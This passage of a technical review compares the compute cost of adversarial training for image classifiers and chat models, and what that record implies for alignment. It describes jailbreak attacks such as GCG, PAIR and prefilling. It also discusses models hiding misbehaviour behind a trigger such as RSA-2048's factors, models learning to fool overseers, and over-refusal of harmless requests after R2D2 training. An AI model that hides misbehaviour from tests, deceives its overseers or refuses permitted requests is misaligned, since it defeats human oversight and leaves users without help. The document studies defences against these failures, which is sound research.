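| The same, 300 epochs | 3 | 1,200 | 72.7% | 50.2% |

The first two changes raised robust accuracy by ten points without more adversarial compute. Training for six times as many epochs then added only two points, and a third attack step added 0.7. In 50-epoch training, using one attack step instead of two lowered robust accuracy from 47.5% to 46.4% and required a third fewer passes.

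Training the initial model also takes compute, but developers can often download one that is already pretrained. Ordinary training of a ConvNeXt-T usually takes 300 epochs. Adding 50 epochs with a two-step attack takes half as much compute again, for a total multiplier of about 1.5. With the original first layer, the resulting model reached 46.5% robust accuracy. The multiplier is much lower than on CIFAR-10, partly because ordinary ImageNet training is already long and uses a large dataset.

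Larger networks were a better use of compute than more epochs. The ConvNeXt-B, with 88.8 million parameters, scored 54.4% after 50 epochs. One pass through it takes about 3.5 times as much compute as one through the ConvNeXt-T, but the run still took about 40% less adversarial compute than training the smaller network for 300 epochs, and the resulting model was almost five points more robust. Extending the run to 250 epochs raised the score to 56.1%, and a third attack step added only 0.14 points. The larger network also takes 3.5 times as much compute to run after training, which could outweigh the saving for a heavily used model.

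Huang's group started from a pretrained ConvNeXt-B and trained it with 4 million generated images and a diffusion teacher. It reached 56.42% after 100 epochs with a three-step attack, about the same as Singh's best result at the training resolution, which took 250 epochs. Huang's group may have needed fewer epochs partly because its starting network had learned from much more than ImageNet. Generated images raised the group's score from 49.40% to 54.34% before it added the teacher. But Singh and colleagues had reached 54.34% with a standard ConvNeXt-B in 50 epochs without generated images, so the images may partly have made up for a weaker training recipe.

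Much larger gains have come from real data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvXL in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. It trains very large vision transformers on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion images from the web. The largest network reached about 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Scale therefore raised robustness substantially on ImageNet, where the CIFAR-10 scaling laws may not apply. To keep the compute manageable, they did most of the training on shortened inputs with a weak attack, which reduced the computation in the inner loop, then finished with a short period of full-size inputs and a stronger attack.

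### Reusing robust models and updating fewer weights

A developer can adapt one robust model to many uses instead of training a new one for each. Singh's group took networks trained at 4/255 on ImageNet and trained them for another 25 epochs at 8/255. Their ConvNeXt-B reached 33.2% robust accuracy, compared with 28.7% for the best earlier network, which had trained at the larger radius from scratch for 110 epochs. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it scored 58.17% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.55% on clean images. Its robust accuracy was 7.7 points higher than that of weight-averaged PGD training without extra data in Pan and Yao's benchmark, but the network was larger and had also trained on over a million ImageNet images.

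Starting from an ordinary pretrained network gives much less robustness. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adversarially fine-tuned a vision transformer that initially had no robustness. Updating all its weights for 40 epochs gave 41.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The two studies used different architectures and training recipes, but the 17-point gap between their results suggests that much of the benefit comes from the earlier robust training.

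Wang's group tested whether fine-tuning needs to change all the weights. They added up the size of each weight's gradient throughout adversarial training and found that 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the total. Setting those weights to zero in a robust network cut its accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% only lowered it to 39.48%. Their method, SAFT, therefore first runs one epoch to find the 5% of weights with the largest gradients in the layers that hold most of the weights, then updates only those.

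| Fine-tuning method | Weights updated | AutoAttack | Clean accuracy | Peak memory | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.2 million | 41.16% | 85.04% | 6.55 GiB | 1.118 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 38.63% | 79.51% | 6.13 GiB | 1.629 |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 41.61% | 82.55% | 5.58 GiB | 1.114 |

LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It was less robust than SAFT and slower than full fine-tuning. On Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 4.89%, compared with 14.34% for SAFT and 14.92% for full fine-tuning.

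SAFT lowered peak memory by 15% but saved no time. Wang and colleagues explain that their program still computes every gradient and then discards most of them. They suggest choosing whole rows or blocks of weights, which a graphics card could skip. Even skipping the weight gradient completely would save only about 4% of the compute, because by the refined count it is one of the 23 units in an update with a ten-step attack.

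## The cost of adversarial training for language models, 2019 to 2026

Adversarial training for image classifiers relies on making small changes to pixel values. Text can't be changed this way because a language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and there are no intermediate values between them. An attacker therefore has to search for a harmful combination of tokens, and training against such searches can take thousands of times as many network passes as training without an attack. In 2024 researchers replaced the search with small changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. This reduced the number of passes to about 8 times that of training without an attack, close to the multiplier for ten-step PGD on images, but the resulting robustness does not always carry over to real prompts.

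Most of this research is about refusals. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the jailbreak works. A lower rate means a more robust model.

### Why searching for prompts is slow

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. The gradient shows how to change an embedding to make a harmful reply more likely, but the changed embedding almost never matches any token. Trying every combination of tokens is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to add ten tokens to a prompt.

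Practical attacks use the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then run the model on many candidates to find the best one. The standard attack of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100 graphics card to produce one adversarial prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters.

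In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted the network passes each attack takes. One GCG step takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, so five steps take 2,570 passes, while ten PGD steps take 20. By the refined count, the multiplier for an attacked example is about 858 with five GCG steps and 7.7 with ten PGD steps.

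### FreeLB and word embeddings

Researchers applied fast adversarial training to language before jailbreaks became a concern. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) adapted free training to BERT and RoBERTa, two models for understanding text. Because tokens are discrete, the method changed the embeddings instead.

FreeLB takes K attack steps on each batch. As in free training, every backward pass gives a gradient for the attack and one for the weights. But FreeLB saves the weight gradients and applies their average in a single update:

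θ ← θ − τ · (1/K) · Σ ∇_θ L(θ, X + δₜ, y), summed over t = 0, …, K − 1

Here X is the embeddings of the text and δₜ is the alteration after t steps. The weights stay fixed during the attack, so the alterations do not go out of date as they do in free training. However, each update still takes K forward-backward passes, only one fewer than the K + 1 usually counted for PGD training. FreeLB also doesn't divide the number of epochs by K, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead remains significant.

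FreeLB was designed to improve language models' accuracy on ordinary text, although adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. The experiments measured robustness only to changes in the embeddings, so the results provide little evidence about attacks with real text.

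Zhu and colleagues also questioned how YOPO works. If a network's first layer is linear, as in YOPO's original code, several attack steps through that layer are equivalent to one longer step. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, in which the number of full passes mattered more than the number of attack steps.

### R2D2: training against searched prompts

Mazeika's group developed the first method that clearly made a chat model more robust by training it against searched prompts. The method, R2D2, borrows from free training the idea of keeping old attacks and improving them. It stores a pool of 180 adversarial prompts, and each update has three stages:

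1. The program picks eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. It improves each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. It updates the weights to make the harmful replies less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. The same update includes ordinary conversations, so that the model stays useful.

Every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

The full run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100 cards, or 128 card-hours. Searching from scratch for eight prompts per update would have required 4,000 searches of 20 minutes each, or about 1,300 card-hours. Storing the prompts therefore made training roughly ten times as fast.

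The GCG attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size with conventional safety training. R2D2 helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, the R2D2 model got 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without R2D2.

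The MT-Bench score did not reflect a more serious loss of usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues gave the model 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the requests in its safety training, and it answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely, so it had partly learned to refuse requests because of how they were phrased.

The search multiplies the compute for this stage of training but adds little to the total for building the model. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations, or roughly 93,000 card-hours if an A100 runs at 40% of its peak speed. R2D2's 128 card-hours would add about 0.14% to that. Image classifiers usually need adversarial training for most or all of their training, so their total compute rises by a much larger factor. There is also little sign that robust chat models must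 be larger. *HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within six model families, though those models had conventional safety training, not R2D2.

### Training on altered embeddings

Xhonneux's group removed the token search from training. Their method, CAT, takes a harmful request and runs ten PGD steps on its embeddings, each making a particular harmful reply more likely. The radius limits how far each token's embedding can move, usually to 5–10% of the average embedding's size. CAT then updates the model to lower this loss:

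−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′)

In this formula, f is the probability the model gives to a reply, x + δ is the altered request, y is a refusal and ŷ is the harmful reply. The last term trains the model to give a normal answer y′ to an ordinary request x′. The actual method also weights these terms and limits how far training can push the first two. A variant called CAPO discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour instead of training it on ordinary requests.

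In CAT, only one example in eight is a harmful request that needs an attack, so by the group's count, a CAT update takes only about twice as many passes as the same update without attacks. On one A100, a CAT update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,567.8 seconds for an R2D2 update. At that speed, a full CAT run of 780 updates would take about 42 minutes.

The group claims that its training takes 299 times less compute than R2D2. It calculated this figure for CAPO, assuming that R2D2 runs for 2,000 updates with 32 harmful prompts each, but *HarmBench* lists 500 updates with eight. With the *HarmBench* settings and the same amount of ordinary chat data per update, the saving is smaller but still large, at a factor of about 19 for CAPO and 45 for CAT.

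The table shows some of the group's results. The last column gives the share of the 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
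| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |

Training on altered embeddings made all three models much more robust to GCG, although it used no prompts found by search. Altering the embeddings was essential. When the group trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma the same way but without the alterations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one prompt in 40.

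CAT's protection against PAIR varied by model. PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to the CAT-trained Mistral model, and CAT did nothing to protect Phi-3-mini from it. CAT also lowered the MT-Bench scores in the table by 0.75 to 1.8 points. It avoided R2D2's extreme refusals on the 40 harmless requests, but the difference was smaller in a larger test. Of 5,700 multiple-choice questions asked in chat format, the CAT-trained Zephyr model refused 217 and the R2D2 model refused 308.

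Continuous attacks have removed most of the search time from training, but testing whether the training worked still requires the slow search, so these success rates come from only 40 harmful requests. At 20 minutes per prompt, a GCG test of one 7-billion-parameter model takes about 13 hours, many times longer than training it with CAT.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Later layers represent more abstract features of the text, so altering their activations might expose harmful behaviour that small changes to the input would not. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) combined LAT with altered embeddings.

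In their version, PGD changes the activations at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each. It alters only the activations for the request, searching for changes that make a harmful reply more likely and a refusal less likely. The weight update then makes the harmful reply less likely and the refusal more likely. Another loss term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

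The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Plain refusal training uses the same kinds of harmful requests and refusals as adversarial training, but no attack. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply for it. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Relative compute | PAIR success | Prefilling success | GCG success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
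| Original model | – | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Plain refusal training | 1 | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Embedding attacks and LAT | 9 | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

Plain refusal training stopped most of the GCG and prefilling attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, using a ninth of the compute of adversarial training. Adversarial training cut the remaining successes by half or more, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Attack success may be lower than the table shows, because the group estimates that in some cases most of the attacks that the automatic grader labelled successful had actually failed.

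Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT on Llama 2 with R2D2, which took 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training. LAT did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure, and the model answered slightly more harmless requests (96.2% against 93.8%). LAT took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, probably because R2D2's attack, GCG, tests its candidates in large batches and needs few backward passes, so each pass is fast. Counting passes therefore exaggerates the time that continuous attacks save. The group also tried combining LAT with R2D2, but training became unstable.

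### Compute per training example

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* puts all three methods on one scale. Weiyi He and colleagues trained models to classify text and estimated the operations needed for a training example of 512 tokens. They use the refined count. For a model with N parameters and a text of T tokens, CAT with k attack steps takes about

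(4k + 8) · NT

operations, because each attack step takes 4NT and the update takes 8NT. Plain fine-tuning takes 6NT, so the multiplier for CAT's ten steps is 48/6 = 8. CAT uses LoRA, but this saves little compute because the gradients still have to pass through the whole network.

LAT can save some computation by stopping each attack step's backward pass at the layer it alters. In these experiments it also used eight attack steps, compared with CAT's ten. With eight steps, CAT's multiplier would have been 6.7, slightly lower than LAT's. Even if the attack took no compute, LAT's multiplier would be about 2, because each update trains on both the clean and attacked versions of the text.

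The group's own method reduces the compute for both the update and the attack. For the update, it freezes the model and learns a small correction to the activations at one layer:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The method learns W, b and the matrix R, which selects 64 directions in the activation h. Together, these make up at most 0.02% of the model's parameters. The rest of the model is frozen, so the update's backward pass can stop at the corrected layer.

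The attack runs on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which contain about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters. The program keeps the neurons with the largest product of activation and gradient, since changing them should affect the loss most. It then applies the alteration found by the attack to the full model.

Which neurons are removed matters. On Pythia-1.4B, a small model, removing a quarter of the neurons by this score raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, while removing a quarter at random raised it to 95%. Removing half by the score raised it to 89%.

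The table shows results on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. The multipliers over plain fine-tuning are calculated from the published operation counts and model sizes.

| Model | Training | Operations per example (trillions) | Multiplier | Clean accuracy | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R2D2 | 3,750 | 163 | 100% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAT | 184.5 | 8.0 | 98% | 8% |
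| Llama-3.1-8B | LAT | 167.0 | 7.2 | 95% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | He's method | 139.8 | 6.1 | 98% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | R2D2 | 331.2 | 35 | 96% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | CAT | 75.9 | 8.0 | 97% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LAT | 66.4 | 7.0 | 95% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | He's method | 39.2 | 4.1 | 98% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | R2D2 | 161.7 | 40 | 100% | 19% |
| Pythia-1.4B | CAT | 32.2 | 8.0 | 98% | 19% |
| Pythia-1.4B | LAT | 28.6 | 7.1 | 96% | 14% |
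| Pythia-1.4B | He's method | 19.6 | 4.9 | 94% | 33% |

LAT produced the most robust version of each of the three models. The method from He et al. used 30% less compute than LAT on average, but the GCG attack succeeded against it two to eight times as often as against LAT. On Llama, the method saved only 16%, and the published figure for Llama matches the group's formula only if the attack ran on a copy of the model with all its neurons.

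R2D2's multipliers vary because this version searches for prompts separately and spreads the compute over the training examples that follow. On Llama, the compute for each round of searching was spread over half as many examples as on the other models. R2D2 also had the worst robustness on Llama, despite using over 20 times the compute of LAT, though the group notes that more rounds might have helped.

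In the group's timing tests on two of the models, its method took 32% less time per update than LAT on Pythia and 13% less on Qwen, compared with the 41% expected on Qwen from the operation count. The memory savings were larger and could matter more to a developer with a single graphics card. Peak memory on Qwen fell from 56.4 to 14.8 GB.

### Stronger and unfamiliar attacks

On IMDB, GCG succeeded less often against LAT than against R2D2 on all three models, but the same study found the reverse on PasswordMatch, an artificial task with prompts of only 12 to 20 tokens. There, GCG succeeded on 92% of prompts with no defence, 88% with LAT, 52% with He's method and 4% with R2D2. LAT's small internal changes apparently did not prepare the model for an attack that added ten tokens to such a short prompt, whereas R2D2 had trained the model on attacks of that kind. On a spam-detection task with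 longer texts, GCG succeeded 29% of the time against LAT, 11% against R2D2 and 8% against He's method.

GCG ran for only ten rounds in these tests, so a longer search might break more of the models. He's group also recommends testing with attacks designed to target its defence, such as attacks that exploit knowledge of which layer the defence corrects.

Adversarially trained chat models have had mixed results against stronger attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that had broken the original Phi-3-mini on every request, and it failed completely against both the CAT and CAPO versions. But all the group's models failed when the attacker could alter the embeddings without limit. Such an attacker needs access to the model's internals, so this matters mainly for models that anyone can download. Sheshadri's group found prompts by hand that broke its own LAT-trained Llama 3,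 though it describes them as relatively hard to find.

Training on a mixture of attacks could help. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method by Csaba Dékány and colleagues that adds some token attacks to continuous training while keeping the running time close to CAT's. The paper also cites a 2025 result that would reduce the computation needed to train on searched prompts. Shaopeng Fu and colleagues found that training on short adversarial suffixes (tokens added to the end of a prompt) protects against much longer ones. The protected length grows as the square of the training length, so doubling the training length would quadruple the protected length.

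*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers some theory on why training on altered embeddings protects against real prompts. It uses a simplified model that learns from worked examples in its prompt. The model is trained on altered embeddings, and the attacker changes the last few examples in the original input. This attack resembles an adversarial suffix, but the model's inputs are continuous numbers, so the analysis doesn't account for the fact that real tokens are discrete.

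### One attack step and catastrophic overfitting

Cutting PGD from ten steps to one would reduce the compute for an attacked example from 23 units to 5 by the refined count. Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers, and it may do the same in language models.

In a small test, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma using CAPO with a single step as long as the radius. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. The MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. They concluded that one step gives similar robustness to ten but slightly less usefulness.

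The result shows no sign of a collapse, but it comes from one model and 40 requests, and GCG could miss a collapse. GCG uses gradients to choose its candidates, and a collapsed image classifier has misleading gradients. If a collapsed language model does too, GCG could fail against it even though the model is not robust. PAIR would be a better check because it uses no gradients. A multi-step attack on the embeddings within the training radius would test for a collapse more directly, as PGD does for images.

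## What the image-classifier record implies for alignment methods

Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests is one of the easier uses of adversarial training in AI safety, because the developer has a list of such requests and knows the right response to each. Alignment researchers also hope to use adversarial training against failures nobody has listed, such as a model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. Refusal training partly meets the conditions that the savings in image classification relied on, but training against unlisted failures mostly does not.

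### Training and performance competitiveness

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes two ways in which a safe method can fail to be competitive. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing all of that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do.

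Developers may not use a safe method, even if it works, when it makes them spend more or finish later than competitors who don't use it. If the resulting system is also less capable, customers have a reason to choose a competitor's. Hubinger compares this with building nothing, which is safe in itself but doesn't change what everyone else builds. His definition also means that no multiplier is acceptable or unacceptable in general, because a developer two years ahead can accept a delay that would ruin one who is two months ahead.

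### Searching for unacceptable behaviour

Hubinger's earlier post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops a proposal by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who mentored the work. An adversary looks for inputs on which a model would act unacceptably, and training penalises the model for its behaviour on them. "Acceptable" is a much weaker standard than "good", since honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest are both acceptable. Christiano hopes that a model which is always acceptable and performs well on average would be good enough, and that requiring acceptability would not make a hard task much harder.

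The post explains why ordinary testing isn't sufficient. Suppose a model has acted acceptably k times in training and will act n times in deployment, all the cases are independent draws from the same distribution, and every failure rate was equally likely at the outset. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in deployment is then

n / (k + n + 1)

Under a deliberately pessimistic assumption about failure rates, a system that has acted acceptably a million times has a 50% chance of failing at least once in the next million acts and a 99% chance in the next 100 million. Even allowing for that pessimism, random testing gives strong assurance only when training covers far more cases than deployment.

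Adversarial training gives less assurance still if the model can tell training from deployment. The post's example uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. A model could behave well unless its input contains those primes. Even an adversary who understood the model perfectly couldn't write the input that makes it misbehave, but the model might receive that input in deployment if someone finds and publishes the primes. A date could be a simpler trigger.

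Relaxed adversarial training therefore lets the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. The post calls such a description a pseudo-input, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", which the adversary can write without factoring the number. The training penalty depends on the probability that the situation arises in deployment multiplied by the probability that the model would then act unacceptably. If these are 20% and 90%, the penalty reflects an 18% risk.

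The relaxation makes the search easier by moving the work to the overseer, who has to estimate the second probability without running the model on the input. That requires looking inside the model, and the post concludes that the approach has little chance of working without much better transparency tools.

Five of the eleven proposals in Hubinger's overview include relaxed adversarial training. In the simplest of these, the overseer is a human who can consult the model itself. Hubinger expects that relaxed adversarial training could use much more of the overseer's capacity than occasional checks would, although training a model directly to pass a check also makes it more likely to pass. The model could still learn to satisfy the overseer while remaining unsafe, much as single-step training can produce an image classifier that resists only the attack used in training.

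### Redwood Research's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training without a limit on the attacker's changes. They built a filter for a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The filter must reject any continuation that introduces a new physical injury. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler describes the injuries as a stand-in for catastrophic behaviour by a future AI system.

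The filter was a classifier with 304 million parameters, initially trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. The group then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote 1,492 excerpts by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. In the next round, GPT-3, a larger language model, reworded the successful ones to produce 12,514 more. For the last 4,904, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. People had to label all of these excerpts because no program could reliably decide whether a story contained an injury.

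The group measured robustness by how many minutes a contractor needed to find one failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to find injuries that a filter for story excerpts missed, whether or not they had a tool to help them search. It made no measurable difference on ordinary excerpts. The filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a random test set both before and after the training.

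Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gave a more critical account of the project. The group had hoped to build a system in which no one could find a failure, but it fell well short. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher wrote a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The group also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks.

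Redwood Research did not regard this as proof that the approach fails, because it would have made several choices differently. The instructions led contractors to write borderline cases, so the classifier saw few blatant injuries of the kind it later missed. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks.

Human attackers are slow, which makes frequent updates difficult. PGD training creates a new attack for every image at every update. At 13 minutes per failure, human attackers would need about seven hours to do the same for a batch of 32 excerpts. About 62% of the 4,904 tool-assisted excerpts contained injuries, so finding them took roughly 660 to 1,300 hours at 13 to 26 minutes each. Training on the results took very little compute. If an excerpt averages 100 tokens, one pass through the whole training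 set would take an A100 graphics card about four minutes at 40% of its peak speed. A per-update multiplier that counts only network passes would therefore leave out nearly all of the time required.

These times are for contractors working with small models in 2022. Automated searches such as GCG have since replaced people for some tasks. But GCG requires a target harmful reply, and Ziegler and colleagues had nothing comparable. They had tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker.

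### Four conditions behind the image savings

The faster methods for image classifiers relied on four features of the problem. The table shows how far each feature applies to two uses in alignment.

| Condition | Image classifiers | Refusing known harmful requests | Preventing unforeseen or hidden misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack can follow a gradient | Yes | Inside the model, but not from one real prompt to another | Only if a differentiable score measures the misbehaviour |
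| The right answer is known | Yes | Usually | Often only after careful judgement |
| The allowed changes form a small fixed set | Yes | Only inside the model | No |
| A stronger attack cheaply exposes a failed defence | Usually | Yes, but the attack takes longer | Not if the trigger is hard to produce |

Free training, YOPO and FGSM all get more use out of the gradient with respect to the pixels. Redwood's tool also used a gradient, but only to highlight words for a person to change. Refusal training needed much less compute once researchers could follow gradients through a language model's embeddings and activations. For the model with the RSA-2048 trigger, a gradient at the input doesn't help find the primes. An attack on the activations might do better by changing the internal signal that indicates whether the primes are present. Like a pseudo-input, it can represent a situation without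 an actual prompt. However, it may create internal states that no prompt could cause, and training the model to behave well in those states could waste effort or reduce its abilities.

Image researchers can also reuse their labels. An altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so researchers using Mądry's recipe could train on about 200 attacked versions of each CIFAR-10 image without relabelling them. The original labels usually still apply because the changes are small, though even at a radius of 8/255 some attacks on CIFAR-10 alter what people see. In Redwood's project, a few changed words could add or remove an injury, so every new example needed a new label. For more capable systems, judging the examples may be the hard part, for instance when a model proposes a plan whose harm an overseer can't recognise.

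The small radius also helps explain why one attack step can be enough, since the loss is often nearly linear so close to the original image. No similar property is known for the set of all stories or situations a deployed system might meet. Limiting how far an embedding can change restores a small set, but real attackers don't have to stay within that limit, and rewording a request still defeated some models trained on altered embeddings.

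Quick, strong tests may have mattered most to the research itself. A short PGD test could reveal that a network trained with single-step attacks had collapsed, so researchers could discard a bad idea in minutes. On Redwood's random test set of 100,033 labelled excerpts, the best and worst classifiers differed by one missed injury. Redwood would have needed more than two million labelled excerpts per classifier to reliably distinguish one that misses two injuries per 100,000 excerpts from one that misses a single injury. A targeted search is far more efficient, as the 40-minute attack showed, but a failed search is weak evidence that a more skilled attacker would also fail. More attack steps also don't help against a model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger nobody can produce.

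Refusal training meets enough of these conditions for image research to be a useful guide to how much compute it needs. The comparison fails for hidden misbehaviour because of problems with the labels and tests, which faster attacks do not solve.

### The share of training that bears the extra cost

Even a large multiplier may be affordable if it applies to a small part of training. Let s be the share of a standard run's compute that needs adversarial training, and m the multiplier for that part. The rest still takes 1 − s, so the overall factor is

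(1 − s) + s · m = 1 + s(m − 1)

The next table uses invented values. The multiplier of 8 matches the usual count for PGD-7, and the multiplier of 2 matches a single-step attack.

| Share of compute s | m = 8 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 |

Suppose a developer has a lead of six months and a standard training run takes four. On the same hardware, a factor of 1.35 lengthens the run to 5.4 months, which uses up 1.4 months of the lead. A factor of 4.5 lengthens it to 18 months, and the 14-month delay eliminates the lead. The developer could shorten the delay by buying more hardware. The single-step attack saves 22% of the compute when the share is 0.05 and two-thirds when it is 0.5.

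Current methods for language models belong in the first row or below it, because developers add refusal training after the model has learned from most of its data. Relaxed adversarial training might belong in the last row. Hubinger thinks its main advantage over occasional checks is that it steers the model away from deception throughout training, before the model can learn to hide anything. If steering throughout training is necessary, s is close to 1 and the full multiplier applies.

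The multiplier could also be much higher than 8, because it has to include the overseer's compute. Suppose that judging one output takes 100 forward passes through a model of the same size. A standard update takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per example, so judging every output would raise the multiplier to about 34, even if the attack took no compute. Judging only one output in a hundred would bring it down to about 1.3. Such savings would have to come from better oversight or from choosing which outputs to judge, much as Ye's group chose which images to attack.

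### Lost capability and the prospects for robustness

Faster training can make the finished system perform worse. Free training, for example, saved time but lowered clean accuracy. By Hubinger's criteria, it improved training competitiveness but reduced performance competitiveness. In chat models, the same kind of loss appears as refusals of harmless requests and lower test scores.

Redwood's filter did better on this point. Ziegler and colleagues set it to reject any continuation with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. At that threshold it rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, yet raters preferred filtered text to unfiltered text 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Running the filter did take extra computation, because it rejected 50–60% of proposed sentences and the story model had to write two or more for each one accepted.

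This gives some reason to expect that robustness will reduce performance less in alignment than in image classification. A story can continue in many harmless ways, so a filter can reject doubtful sentences with little loss of quality, whereas an image classifier has to name the object even when it is unsure. Ziegler and colleagues caution that filtering may reduce quality more on other tasks.

Redwood Research offers a further reason for optimism. Its classifier often failed because it didn't recognise that a scene involved an injury, a mistake that a larger model would make less often. The catastrophes that worry the group most, such as an AI system hacking into its own data centre and feeding its operators false information, require great skill. A system that skilled should be able to refrain easily, given the right incentives. If so, robustness would not need the large increases in model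 size and data that it has needed on CIFAR-10. But even if the behaviour is easy to learn, developers would still need a way to find the cases that training has missed.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, is less hopeful about robustness, noting that machine-learning researchers have given the problem a great deal of attention and made only modest progress. Since its publication, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by only a few points. The article also argues that most alignment schemes depend on helper models that train or check the main one. If those helpers can be fooled, a main model trained to satisfy them may learn to fool them, and making the attack faster would not prevent this. The article therefore favours designing alignment methods that tolerate faulty helpers. It considers this approach neglected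 and plausibly workable, but still in need of development.
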